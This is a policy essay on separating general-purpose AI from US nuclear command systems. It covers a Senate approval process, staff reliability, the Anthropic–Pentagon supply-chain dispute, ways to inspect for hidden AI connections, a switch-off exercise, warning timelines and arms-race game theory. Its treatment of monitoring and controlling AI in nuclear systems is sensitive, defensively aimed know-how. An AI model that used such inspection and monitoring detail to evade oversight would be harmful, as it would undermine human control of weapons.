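Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), has the most detailed approval process of the proposals. Suppose a warning centre wants a language model to turn satellite and radar reports into three sentences for officers in a threat conference. The request would go through the steps below, which come from the text Gillibrand introduced on 2 June.

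1. Lawyers check whether the bill bans the tool. It doesn't, because the model neither selects targets nor launches anything.
2. Officials decide whether the use is "high-consequence". If it isn't, the remaining steps don't apply.
3. The Pentagon tests the model under realistic conditions, reviews the law and policy, and documents how the model can fail. It also prepares training, logs, monitoring, a way for operators to switch the model off, and a fallback.
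4. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approves the use in writing.
5. The Pentagon names the person or chain of people accountable for it.
6. The secretary notifies the armed services committees at least 15 days before the first operational use.

The second step isn't certain, because the bill's definition of a high-consequence use mentions NC3 but covers only uses that the secretary designates. The list of uses that the secretary must designate includes AI that selects nuclear targets or carries out a launch, which the bill bans anyway, but it doesn't mention warning. The summary from Senator Gillibrand's office, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), lists "nuclear" among the uses covered, so the gap may be an accident of drafting. A secretary could still designate the summariser under a general category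 for AI that risks strategic surprise or major mission failure, but a secretary in a hurry could decide that a summary is only office work.

Testing is the hardest step because nobody has data from a real mass attack. The bill applies each requirement "as appropriate to the application", which is reasonable for a law covering everything from cyber operations to logistics, but it leaves the approving official to decide how much testing is enough. The accountable person must also have the information needed to understand the model's important outputs, "to the extent technically feasible". That may be very little for a language model, so this requirement is weakest for the systems that are hardest to understand.

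Congress receives a notice but has no vote. The notice covers only the first deployment of a "category" of AI, so if the secretary defined the category as "decision support for warning", a second, much more capable model could follow without another notice. The bill is much stricter about autonomous weapons that fall outside its exceptions. The Pentagon could field one only if Congress passed a resolution naming it, and that permission would expire after three years, whereas approval for the warning summariser would have no expiry date.

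In "extraordinary circumstances" the secretary may send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, so the committees might not learn of a model deployed during a crisis until the crisis is over. The tests and written approval must still come before deployment, but the official deciding how much testing is appropriate would be under the same pressure as everyone else. The bill would not require anyone to remove the model after the crisis.

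The bill would still be better than no public process. It would create records, name a responsible person and require someone senior to sign. Congress could turn it into a separation rule with fairly small changes, such as a ban on general-purpose models in warning and message systems, an end date for every exception, and a new notice whenever the model changes.

### The people who keep the boundary

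Technicians and officers apply these rules, often at night while trying to fix a fault. Under the US military's two-person rule for nuclear weapons, each person must know enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. The same rule would suit anyone who opens a gateway, loads an update or connects a test device to the core, but an AI assistant should not count as the second person.

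Several human checks can fail together when everyone expects somebody else to have looked. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the missiles carried no warheads. Several people had skipped or rushed the required checks, and the bomber flew to Louisiana before anyone noticed. It would have helped if one person had looked at the missiles properly, while more signatures on the form probably would not have.

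People with nuclear duties also go through the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and continues to monitor them for medical, psychological and conduct problems. In some years of the 1970s it removed several thousand people. The programme developed around those who handle weapons and launch orders. A government that takes separation seriously would also have to consider people such as the administrator of a map database that six feeders share, or a supplier's engineer who can change a model overnight. Screening all of them as closely as a launch crew would be expensive and would drive away some good engineers. It is usually better to reduce the number of people with such access, then screen those who remain.

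Staff also have to keep their manual skills. If a model fails or an officer switches it off, people have to do its work, and a staff sized to work with the model will be too small. By Ford's figures for Project Maven, an operator without AI can approve less than two-fifths as many targets an hour as one with it. A warning centre with a similar gap would need either extra people or a rule about which reports to leave unread. Regular drills without AI would show which it needs.

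Commanders also have to be careful how they use the results of drills without AI. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known of cheating. Investigators blamed a culture in which anything less than a near-perfect score could hurt an officer's career. If a poor score in one of these drills can also hurt a career, officers will find ways to use AI in them.

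Staff take a greater risk by reporting a breach than by failing a drill. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. A technician who finds an unauthorized link today may have to report it to the commander who approved it, and may have broken a rule in finding it.

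US law forbids reprisals against service members who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and a similar law protects most defence contractors' employees. But a report about the core will often contain classified information, so the person making it needs someone outside the chain of command who is cleared to hear it. S. 4656 requires AI companies to report incidents but has no clause protecting individuals who speak up. The near-miss repository in the Senate committee's draft would also depend on people being willing to report near misses.

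Aviation offers a good model for reporting mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and mechanics, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone who promptly reports an honest mistake. NASA doesn't regulate the airlines, so people have less reason to fear reporting to it. The core could have a similar system run by staff with security clearance. An officer who admitted to pasting a fault code into a chatbot would keep the job, though deliberate breaches would still need to be punished.

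### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can change what a system does without anyone in the military making a mistake, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court partly over that power. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes the events behind the dispute. Anthropic brought its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies in late 2024 through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In July 2025 it announced a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms.

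Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a legal label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of government systems. The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

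In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

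Both sides' arguments matter for nuclear command, although neither of the assurances was about it. The government can fairly say that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military does, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker may refuse a task. Anthropic can fairly say that a company knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does and shouldn't have to sell the model for uses the company considers unsafe or wrong. A supplier's refusal can also act as a check when the law is vague.

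It would be a weak check on the core, though. A company may not know what happens on a classified network, it can change its terms, and the government can buy from a competitor that sets fewer restrictions. A nuclear safety rule belongs in law, where it would apply to every supplier. The government's argument about influence also applies to any supplier, not only Anthropic, since a company that updates a model can change its behaviour. If that risk is unacceptable in ordinary defence work, it is a good reason to keep all such models out of the warning system.

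Suppliers also have to report problems to the right people. Under S. 4656, a company would have 72 hours to report a stolen or corrupted model and seven days to report newly found vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress, so a committee might not hear of a problem until two weeks after the company found it. The bill's list of required recipients inside the Pentagon includes Cyber Command, but Strategic Command, which is responsible for NC3, would receive the report only if the secretary chose to add it.

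### Replaceable models under state control

Wei and Shu propose a technical answer to this kind of dependence. They want the state to keep what they call decision sovereignty, meaning control over which model and version runs, what it may do, what records it leaves, and who approves any action. Commercial models would produce summaries or options in a standard format. Government-owned software would then check the output against its own rules, choose a fallback if necessary, and pass the result to human reviewers. Because every model would use the same format, the government could replace one with another.

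With this design for the warning summariser, the government could switch to another company's model if its supplier withdrew, without rebuilding the rest. It could also keep a version it had tested and refuse later updates. A company's hidden limits on use would matter less because the important rules would be in the government's software. These advantages fit the June memorandum's instruction that the Pentagon quickly bring in models from several companies.

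But officers would still be reading a summary from a general-purpose model. The government's software could confirm that the summary had the right format and came from an approved version of the model, but these checks wouldn't show whether the summary had left out a doubt. The second company's model, trained on much the same data, might well leave out the same doubt. The design forbids a model's output from triggering an action directly, which helps prevent an automated launch but does much less to keep a president from acting on wrong information.

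Replacing a supplier's model would also be slow in the core. If testers needed six months to certify a new summariser, losing the first supplier would leave the core without a summariser for six months, unless the government kept a second certified model ready. Keeping that backup would put two general-purpose models in the warning system. Staying on an old version avoids surprises from updates but leaves its flaws in place.

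The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Wei and Shu withhold the workings of their design as trade secrets, so outsiders can't test how well it performs. The paper's general approach still seems sensible for logistics, office work and many feeder systems, where the military will use commercial models anyway and mainly needs to avoid depending on one company.

Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. In the core, officials should ask whether the mission could continue if every general-purpose model became unavailable on the same day. If the warning officers could still do their work, they can probably do without the models in normal times. If they couldn't, the core would depend on general-purpose AI no matter how many companies were competing to supply it.

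## Testing whether the separation is real

An inspector should start by stating the separation as a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, the claim could be that no general-purpose model handles data anywhere between the sensors and the warning display, and that warning officers can meet their deadlines without one. "The core is protected from AI" is too vague to test. The inspector also can't rely on the commander's word, because a commander would probably say the officers could manage without these models, and might sincerely believe it, whether or not it was true.

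The inspector can then ask for evidence in this order:

1. The inventory of core systems, feeder systems and connections.
2. A record of the data that actually flows between them.
3. Records of where the software came from.
4. The log of exceptions.
5. The results of an exercise in which staff work with every general-purpose model switched off.

The exercise comes last because it costs the most, and because nobody can switch off a model they don't know about.

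### Comparing the records with the equipment

An inspector can't confirm that AI is absent from equipment that nobody has listed, and a complete list may not exist. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says the NNSA was still working on an inventory of the computer systems in its weapons and factories. The agency estimated that there could be hundreds of thousands of systems for making and monitoring weapons, as MeriTalk's *GAO Chides NNSA for Pace in Addressing Cyber Threats* reports, and was identifying those behind each site's most critical capability. Starting with the systems behind the most critical capabilities would be sensible in the strategic core too.

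If there is an inventory, the inspector should check a random sample of the equipment against it, because staff asked to choose the sample are likely to pick equipment they know is in order. The sample has to be fairly large. If ten of a site's 1,000 devices had an unlisted connection, a random check of 100 devices would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would mean checking about 260 devices.

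Next, technicians record the real traffic. They attach equipment that can copy data from a line but can't send anything, and leave it for perhaps three months, long enough to cover a software update, a repair visit and a major exercise. They should only record traffic on live systems and run any more active tests on a replica, because in one weapon test that GAO reviewed, a simple scan raised safety concerns and the testers had to stop.

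Any traffic that appears in neither the inventory nor the exception log is a breach. A listed line that never carries traffic may be a backup, or someone may have copied the inventory from old drawings.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018, gives good reason to expect that tests will find unexpected connections. Experts and test officials told GAO that weapons programmes had generally not understood the many ways information entered and left their systems. Several programme officials were reassured by having no direct internet connection, but a weapon can depend on another system that has one, such as the electrical system in GAO's example. These findings are about weapons in general, and the public report doesn't compare NC3 with other systems.

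Traffic records won't show a translation that an analyst retyped. To find one, the inspector can pick statements from recent briefings and trace each one back to the original message or picture, asking who or what changed it along the way.

For software, the inspector chooses several installed programs and asks for their source code, build instructions and records of AI use. Reading the contracts first helps, because a supplier may not have kept records that nobody required. In 2021 GAO found that only one of the four services it reviewed, the Air Force, had service-wide guidance on putting cybersecurity requirements into contracts. The next year GAO asked seven of the NNSA's contractors about overseeing their subcontractors' cybersecurity. FedScoop reports that three did not believe their contracts required this oversight, although an NNSA directive did.

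Inspectors should check the closed entries in the exception log as carefully as the open ones. One test report that GAO reviewed found that a programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment. Officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place, and they blamed a contractor. If an entry records that a cable was removed, inspectors should confirm in person that it is gone.

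Another useful test is whether staff would notice a new connection. In GAO's review, one test team worked inside a weapon system for several weeks undetected. Another was deliberately conspicuous and still went unnoticed. Some systems had recorded the testers' activity, but nobody had read the logs. On one system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. An inspector could add a harmless unlisted device to a replica of the core network, monitored in the same way as the real one, and record how long it takes for someone to ask about it.

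### The switch-off exercise

The first four kinds of evidence concern equipment and paperwork. The exercise tests whether people have come to depend on the models, including any missing from the inventory.

The exercise needs a second crew, which works in another room on a replica that receives live sensor data through a one-way link, while the regular officers keep watching the real screens. Otherwise the exercise could weaken a real warning or cause a false one. If the replica works without the models, the inspector can repeat the exercise for a few hours at the live centre, with another centre ready to take over.

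Administrators cut the accounts and connections for every general-purpose model that the exercise crew or its feeders use, because asking people not to use them isn't enough. This includes chat assistants, tools that translate, summarise or write code, and AI features inside ordinary office software. The inspector checks that the usage meters read zero. Staff also set aside recent summaries and translations that a model wrote, because using them would still mean relying on the model. Special-purpose tools such as the missile filter stay on if the government's rule allows them.

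Two weeks would be a reasonable length for an exercise without AI. Suppose a translation desk receives 400 messages a day and its linguists can translate 250 without AI. After one day they are 150 messages behind, which they can clear with overtime. After 14 days they are 2,100 behind, which reveals a shortage that a one-day test would have missed. The crew should know that an exercise will happen in a given season, but not the day it starts. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that people who rely on AI might panic when it fails, and a surprise start would show whether they do.

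During the two weeks the staff have to do all the work that matters:

- assess one false alarm and one simulated attack, contacting the sensor stations themselves
- translate an urgent message and explain how confident they are in it
- draft an option paper for a leader
- send exercise orders, which other crews must decode, authenticate and act on
- repair a fault with only the approved manual
- hand over to the next shift without an AI-written summary

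The normal deadlines should apply during testing. Strategic Command already has standards that inspectors could borrow. Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a June 2020 testing instruction that the command released under freedom of information law. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every necessary action within the time limit. The command also grades the radio links between its airborne command posts and the missile silos, rating a link that works 99% of the time as good and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

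Inspectors could apply such marks once with the models on and once with them off. If crews completed 297 of 300 exercise orders on time with AI and 285 without it, their score would fall from 99% to 95%, or from good to unacceptable by the standard for radio links. The instruction has no measures for AI itself, though Strategic Command may have revised it since 2020.

Several results should count as failures, and they call for different responses:

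| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The crew misses a deadline that it meets with AI | Too few people, or skills they have lost | More staff and practice, then a repeat |
| Data disappears or arrives late, and nobody can explain why | A model was in the path but not in the inventory | Treat the separation claim as false until engineers find the cause |
| Staff turn to a personal phone or another unit's chatbot | The approved methods are too slow | Fix the methods, and expect the same behaviour in a crisis |
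| A program won't start | It depends on an AI service that its job doesn't require | Replace it or remove the feature |
| Nothing changes, even the style of the summaries | A model may still be running | Check the accounts and meters again |

A missed deadline means that the core would struggle without a model, though not necessarily that a model has entered it. Unexplained loss of data is worse because it suggests that the inventory is wrong.

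In the United States, part of this testing could fit into Strategic Command's yearly deterrence exercise. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the commander must report within 30 days on any deficiencies the exercise reveals in NC3 or in leaders' decision-making, and Congress must receive an unedited copy within 60 days. If the exercise included a switch-off, the Pentagon therefore couldn't soften the report before Congress saw it, although the commander would still write it.

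### What a clean result cannot prove

Staff who handle 300 exercise alarms without AI and get every one right could still be failing about once in 100 alarms. If they fail at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. For 300 trials, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.01. For longer runs, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit as solving the equation.

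| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. At one alarm every ten minutes, day and night, the three million trials in the last row would take 57 years. If each yearly exercise counts as one trial, a centre that passed ten in a row could still have a failure rate of about one year in four.

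Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real conditions. Three hundred alarms in two weeks with the same tired crew provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

War also changes the system. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US secretary of defense, who thought a single figure for the reliability of nuclear communications was close to meaningless. During an attack, aircraft move out of range, batteries run down and explosions disturb radio signals, so the chance that a message gets through changes from minute to minute. Crews would also improvise in ways that no one can safely test in peacetime.

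Saltini and Pan suggest an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million per year on the chance of an accidental launch. This could be useful to designers, but a country could not show from its operating record that it had met the limit, because that would take about 30 million years without an accident.

Where tests can't establish that the separation is real, engineers have to argue from the design. To test the claim that no model can send a launch order, testers could let one model try a million times and still know little about next year's model. But if the launch circuit has twelve wires, and an engineer traces each one to a switch that must be turned by hand, the claim holds for any model, however capable. It fails only if the engineer has missed a wire, somebody adds a thirteenth, or a person turns the switch because of false information.

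The inspector's job is then to try to disprove the assumptions, for example by checking whether the one-way link is installed in the right direction and whether the switch breaks the circuit or only sends a signal to a computer. Tests are good for this because a single counterexample refutes an assumption.

A good record can't replace such an argument. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told senators in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but that he couldn't really explain why, because the system had been built fifty years earlier through many different pathways. An inspector who heard the same about a barrier against AI should conclude that it might well be working, but that nobody had shown that it was.

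No physical limit stops an analyst from believing a bad translation, so the inspector can check that part of the core only by sampling. If the inspector traces 300 statements from briefings back to their originals and finds that no model was involved, up to 1% of all such statements could still have come through a model. The inspector can therefore report only a percentage for that part of the core and the date of the check.

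### What existing reviews offer

The American fail-safe reviews are the closest precedent for a full inspection. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to chair an independent committee on preventing accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. The committee produced more than 50 steps in 1992, according to Andreasen's *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024). Large parts of its report are still classified, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) covers only the unclassified findings. The committee's task is public, however. It had to examine both positive and negative control, and an inspector of AI separation should do the same.

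The new review that Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2022 ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The government doesn't appear to have published the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers looked for general-purpose AI. Even if they did, the military has adopted a lot of it since. Three decades passed between the two reviews, but an inspection of AI would be out of date within a year or so.

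Fewer existing methods are available for testing AI itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* calls for a standard one. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up when given data like the data it would handle in use. They would also watch operators use the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the model and its users. Strategic Command, the NNSA, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the method together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it.

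This is a proposal for a framework, with no pass marks. It is also meant for deciding whether to let a model in, whereas the inspector has to establish that none is present. It would still be useful for feeder systems, where a government may accept some AI. But the chief AI office also promotes AI across the Pentagon, so neither of the organisations applying the method would be disinterested.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, adds that general methods for approving AI probably won't carry over to nuclear uses. Participants described models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so passing a test for one job is weak evidence that a model can do another. The federation also wants a new review and new tests whenever a support tool moves towards a more sensitive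 function. An inspector can check for such moves by comparing what each tool does today with the job officials approved it for.

### Who should inspect

In the United States, people responsible for the systems do much of the regular checking. They know the equipment best and already have the clearances, but they are evaluating their own work. Under the U.S. Code, Strategic Command and Cyber Command jointly carry out the yearly cyber assessment of nuclear command. Each commander must state how confident they are that the deterrent would survive a top-tier cyber threat and explain the technical basis for their conclusions. Every two years, officials also assess the nuclear systems they are responsible for.

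Organisations being tested are tempted to secure a good result. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of mock attacks before an exercise the previous summer. GAO found that some weapons officials dismissed test results as unrealistic, and that before about 2014 programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments. Agencies may resist outside studies too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) says that the NNSA tried to withhold the unclassified summary of a congressionally ordered study of ageing plutonium. The group disputes the agency's plans for new warhead cores, so it isn't neutral either.

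Suppliers can limit an inspection without hiding anything. In one case GAO describes, a weapon used its contractor's corporate network, and the testers weren't allowed to attack that network. Another team had only 41 hours to test a system. Contracts for the core should therefore give inspectors access to the supplier's networks and records, and let the inspectors decide how long to stay.

GAO is a good candidate for part of the job because it works for Congress, its auditors can see classified material, and it has examined NC3 before. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an older audit of the six most expensive Air Force NC3 systems, which found that short-term oversight had improved but long-term needs were being neglected. But auditors mostly review other people's tests, so someone else still has to trace the wires and run the exercise.

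A small permanent inspectorate could do that, with its own budget and staff who can't work for the operators or suppliers for some years after they leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar role in civil nuclear power. It inspects security at commercial reactors and must report the results to Congress every year (NRC, *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, 2025). The main difficulty for the core would be recruitment, because few people understand both nuclear command and AI, and most of them have worked for the organisations they would inspect. It would help to pair, for example, a retired warning officer with an engineer from outside the nuclear world.

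Secrecy limits what the inspectorate could publish, but it could still release some information. GAO used a fictitious weapon in its 2018 report to explain real weaknesses without revealing which weapons had them. The inspectorate could publish its methods and pass marks, the number of sites it visited, how many unlisted connections it found and how many remained a year later. It could also say whether the switch-off exercise took place and how long it lasted. An enemy would learn very little from those numbers, and Congress and the public could see whether the number of unlisted connections was falling.

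## Whether the separation survives a crisis or an arms race

A core that passes every inspection in peacetime can still lose its separation later. In a crisis, officers short of time will want the fastest tool available. In an arms race, leaders may decide they need AI if a rival is using it. The boundary can also move in quiet years, through small, reasonable changes that nobody thinks of as decisions about nuclear weapons.

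### The minutes in a missile attack

In Hays's scenario, a Russian first strike comes after months of crisis and leaves 15 to 30 minutes of warning. Hays doesn't break down those minutes, so the first two columns below follow the timetable in Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) for missiles fired from Russian soil. The third column is a rough guess.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What software might save |
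|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the rocket's heat | Nothing, since the data already arrives instantly |
| 1–4 | Warning officers report how confident they are that the threat is real | Up to two minutes |
| 4–9 | Staff reach the president and call the advisers | Perhaps one minute |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | Almost nothing |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, and ground radars pick up the missiles | Nothing, since this time belongs to the president |
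| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends it | Perhaps one minute |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | Nothing, if launching requires human hands |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | |

If these guesses are right, the president would have eleven minutes to decide instead of seven. Ordinary software could probably provide two of the four extra minutes by dialling advisers and formatting the order. Only the faster assessment needs AI, and a special-purpose model might be enough for it.

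Some of the extra time is also of limited use. Ground radars can't detect the missiles until about ten minutes after launch, however good the software is. If the briefing ended at minute seven, the president would have only satellite evidence for the next three minutes. A minute saved after the decision is more useful, because it lets the president wait longer for the radar evidence.

Expert estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ by more than the time AI could save. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in some situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, while Brown and Lewis cite an estimate of at most twelve minutes in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*.

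Better telephone arrangements might help as much as a new model. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, key advisers often failed to join the emergency conference in time, and sometimes none did. But in a long crisis like the one Hays describes, the advisers would probably already be awake and close to a secure line.

AI could save much more time in planning. According to TWZ, General Cotton said in 2024 that if a president asked for something new, he would like to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would fit within the president's seven minutes. This is the strongest argument for using AI here, though there would be little time to check the new plan.

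Missiles from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. At Blair's pace the briefing would end at minute ten and, once ordered, the crews would need five more minutes to fire the first missile, so the president would have no time to deliberate. Saving four minutes would matter much more in this case. But the fastest submarine attacks may not threaten the silos. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that submarine missiles on flattened paths could hit bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but would need a manoeuvring warhead to destroy hardened targets such as silos. Against such an attack, the most urgent job might be to get the president or a successor to safety.

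Hypersonic gliders, such as Russia's Avangard, change the time available to respond less than some warnings suggest. The Deep Cuts Commission (2024), a group of American, German and Russian arms control specialists, found that the gliders don't arrive much sooner than existing ballistic missiles on flattened paths.

Warning times vary by country. Postol (2017) estimated in *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* that Russia had 15 minutes of warning or less, because it relied on radars that can't see over the horizon. Russia has launched more warning satellites since then, so the figure may be out of date. But a government with half as much warning has a stronger reason to want help from machines.

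### Giving up launch on warning

The president has to decide by minute 17 only because the United States wants to be able to fire its 400 land-based missiles before Russian warheads destroy them. Submarines at sea could wait months for an order, according to Blair.

*Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (Wright, Hartung and Gronlund, 2020) recommends that the United States stop planning to launch on warning. The land-based missiles went on high alert when they were more accurate than submarine missiles and the Navy couldn't communicate reliably with its submarines. Neither has been true for decades. Crews could quickly take the missiles off alert with a safety switch that each silo already has. The report proposes that planners then delete the launch-on-warning options and design a decision process without a 30-minute limit, and that the United States eventually retire the missiles.

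Supporters of the missiles argue that an attacker would have to use up hundreds of warheads to destroy them, and that an attack so large would certainly bring retaliation. Wright and colleagues reply that this would still be true if the missiles were off alert, since Russia would have to destroy them to stop the United States from putting them back on alert.

The main objection is that in a crisis, an adversary might attack before the missiles were back on alert, as the Pentagon's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review concluded. Two countries that had both taken missiles off alert might race to restore them. Wright and colleagues would remove the option of re-alerting from the war plans for this reason, but they also say that the United States could re-alert the missiles if submarines became vulnerable. If AI did make submarines easier to find, as McGuire expects, the same risks would return.

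Brown and Lewis suggest leaving the weapons ready but changing the military's instructions. The president would order the military to plan and rehearse on the assumption that retaliation would come days or more after an attack. Some forces would stay on alert to give the president time to find out what had happened.

Defenders of the current policy point out that it already allows a president to wait rather than launch on warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. In practice, however, commanders built a process that pushed the president towards launching. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the United States could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role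 of launch on warning, yet Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still put presidents under the same pressure. New guidance would therefore have to change the exercises as well.

Giving up launch on warning would give leaders hours or days more to decide, while AI would save only a few minutes. Longer deliberation helped during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when, as AI Frontiers notes, officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and later discarded them. Without launch on warning, the United States might lose its land-based missiles, and would depend on submarines and on a command system that could survive the attack. That risk seems worth taking while the submarines remain hard to find, provided the government spends enough on protecting its leaders and communications. A government that keeps launch on warning will find it much harder to keep AI out of the core, because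 it will want every minute AI could save.

One country's choice also affects how long others can wait before launching. American planners have long sought the ability to destroy most enemy nuclear weapons before launch. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* argues that this gives Russia and China a reason to fire sooner. China may already be moving that way. US Air Force general Gebara (2026) told Congress that China's policy was shifting towards launch on warning or an early-warning counterstrike.

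American plans are changing too. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes, and possibly less on some missions for its strategic forces. This shift might ease the pressure on rivals to launch early, but it could also increase the demand for AI, because plans for limited strikes must suit the circumstances at the time.

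### The fear of falling behind

Many officers think that refusing AI would mean losing to a rival that accepts it. According to TWZ, Major General Neuman said in 2025, "If we don't think about AI, then we're going to lose." Neuman wants a human in the loop but thinks speed is probably AI's most important benefit. The argument is strong for conventional war, where armies have to find and strike moving targets before they disappear. It is less clear what a country would lose by keeping general-purpose AI out of its nuclear core.

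There is little public evidence that Russia or China is gaining an advantage of this kind. Russia's Perimeter system is decades old, and *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) describes it as waiting about 15 minutes to an hour for an order to stop before it hands authority to duty officers. None of China's published requests for military AI were for nuclear decisions.

The Soviet Union also provides a warning about relying on computers for strategic advice. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that mostly confirmed their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. American officials who had heard of VRYAN might have wanted their own version, even though it was making the Soviet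 Union less safe.

Governments have misjudged such gaps before. In the 1950s Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and both beliefs were false. This mistake is easier to make about AI, because analysts can count missiles in satellite images but can't use them to tell how good a rival's model is.

Connecting AI to the core may also create weaknesses for a rival to exploit. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which officers, officials and academics faced a crisis. Many players who could hack the other side's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

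### Two versions of the same game

A simple game shows what the argument depends on. Two rival states each choose whether to integrate general-purpose AI into the core or keep it separate. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better. An accident in either country would hurt both, so each state does worse if they both integrate than if they both stay separate.

| Your choice and your rival's | Your payoff, first game | Your payoff, second game |
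|---|---|---|
| Both separate | 10 | 10 |
| You integrate, rival separates | 11 | 9 |
| You separate, rival integrates | 5 | 5 |
| Both integrate | 6 | 6 |

In the first game, a state does better by integrating, whatever its rival does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if the rival separates, and 6 instead of 5 if the rival integrates. Both states therefore integrate and get 6 each, though each would get 10 if both separated. Trust doesn't help, because a state that fully trusts its rival to stay separate still gains by integrating.

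In the second game, each state does best by making the same choice as its rival. Separating is worth 10 and integrating 9 if the rival separates, but separating is worth 5 and integrating 6 if the rival integrates. If *p* is the chance that the rival separates, separating is worth 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) and integrating is worth 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*). Separating is better when *p* is above one half, so each state needs to think its rival is more likely than not to separate.

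The games differ only in the payoff for integrating alone. Neuman's argument therefore depends on whether integration gives a military advantage large enough to outweigh the added risk of an accident.

Whether the separation survives probably depends on the function. Handing the launch decision to AI seems to offer little. McGuire told ChinaTalk that removing the human would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit". Using AI for warning would gain a country perhaps a few minutes, which it could also get by changing its policy. AI that finds submarines or mobile missiles may give a large advantage, but that work can be done outside the core.

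The payoff of 5 for staying separate while the rival integrates may also be too low. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, because deterrence requires enough weapons that would survive an attack, not equal numbers. If a separated core could still retaliate reliably, the payoff might be 7. In the second game, separating would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, and neither state would need to trust the other.

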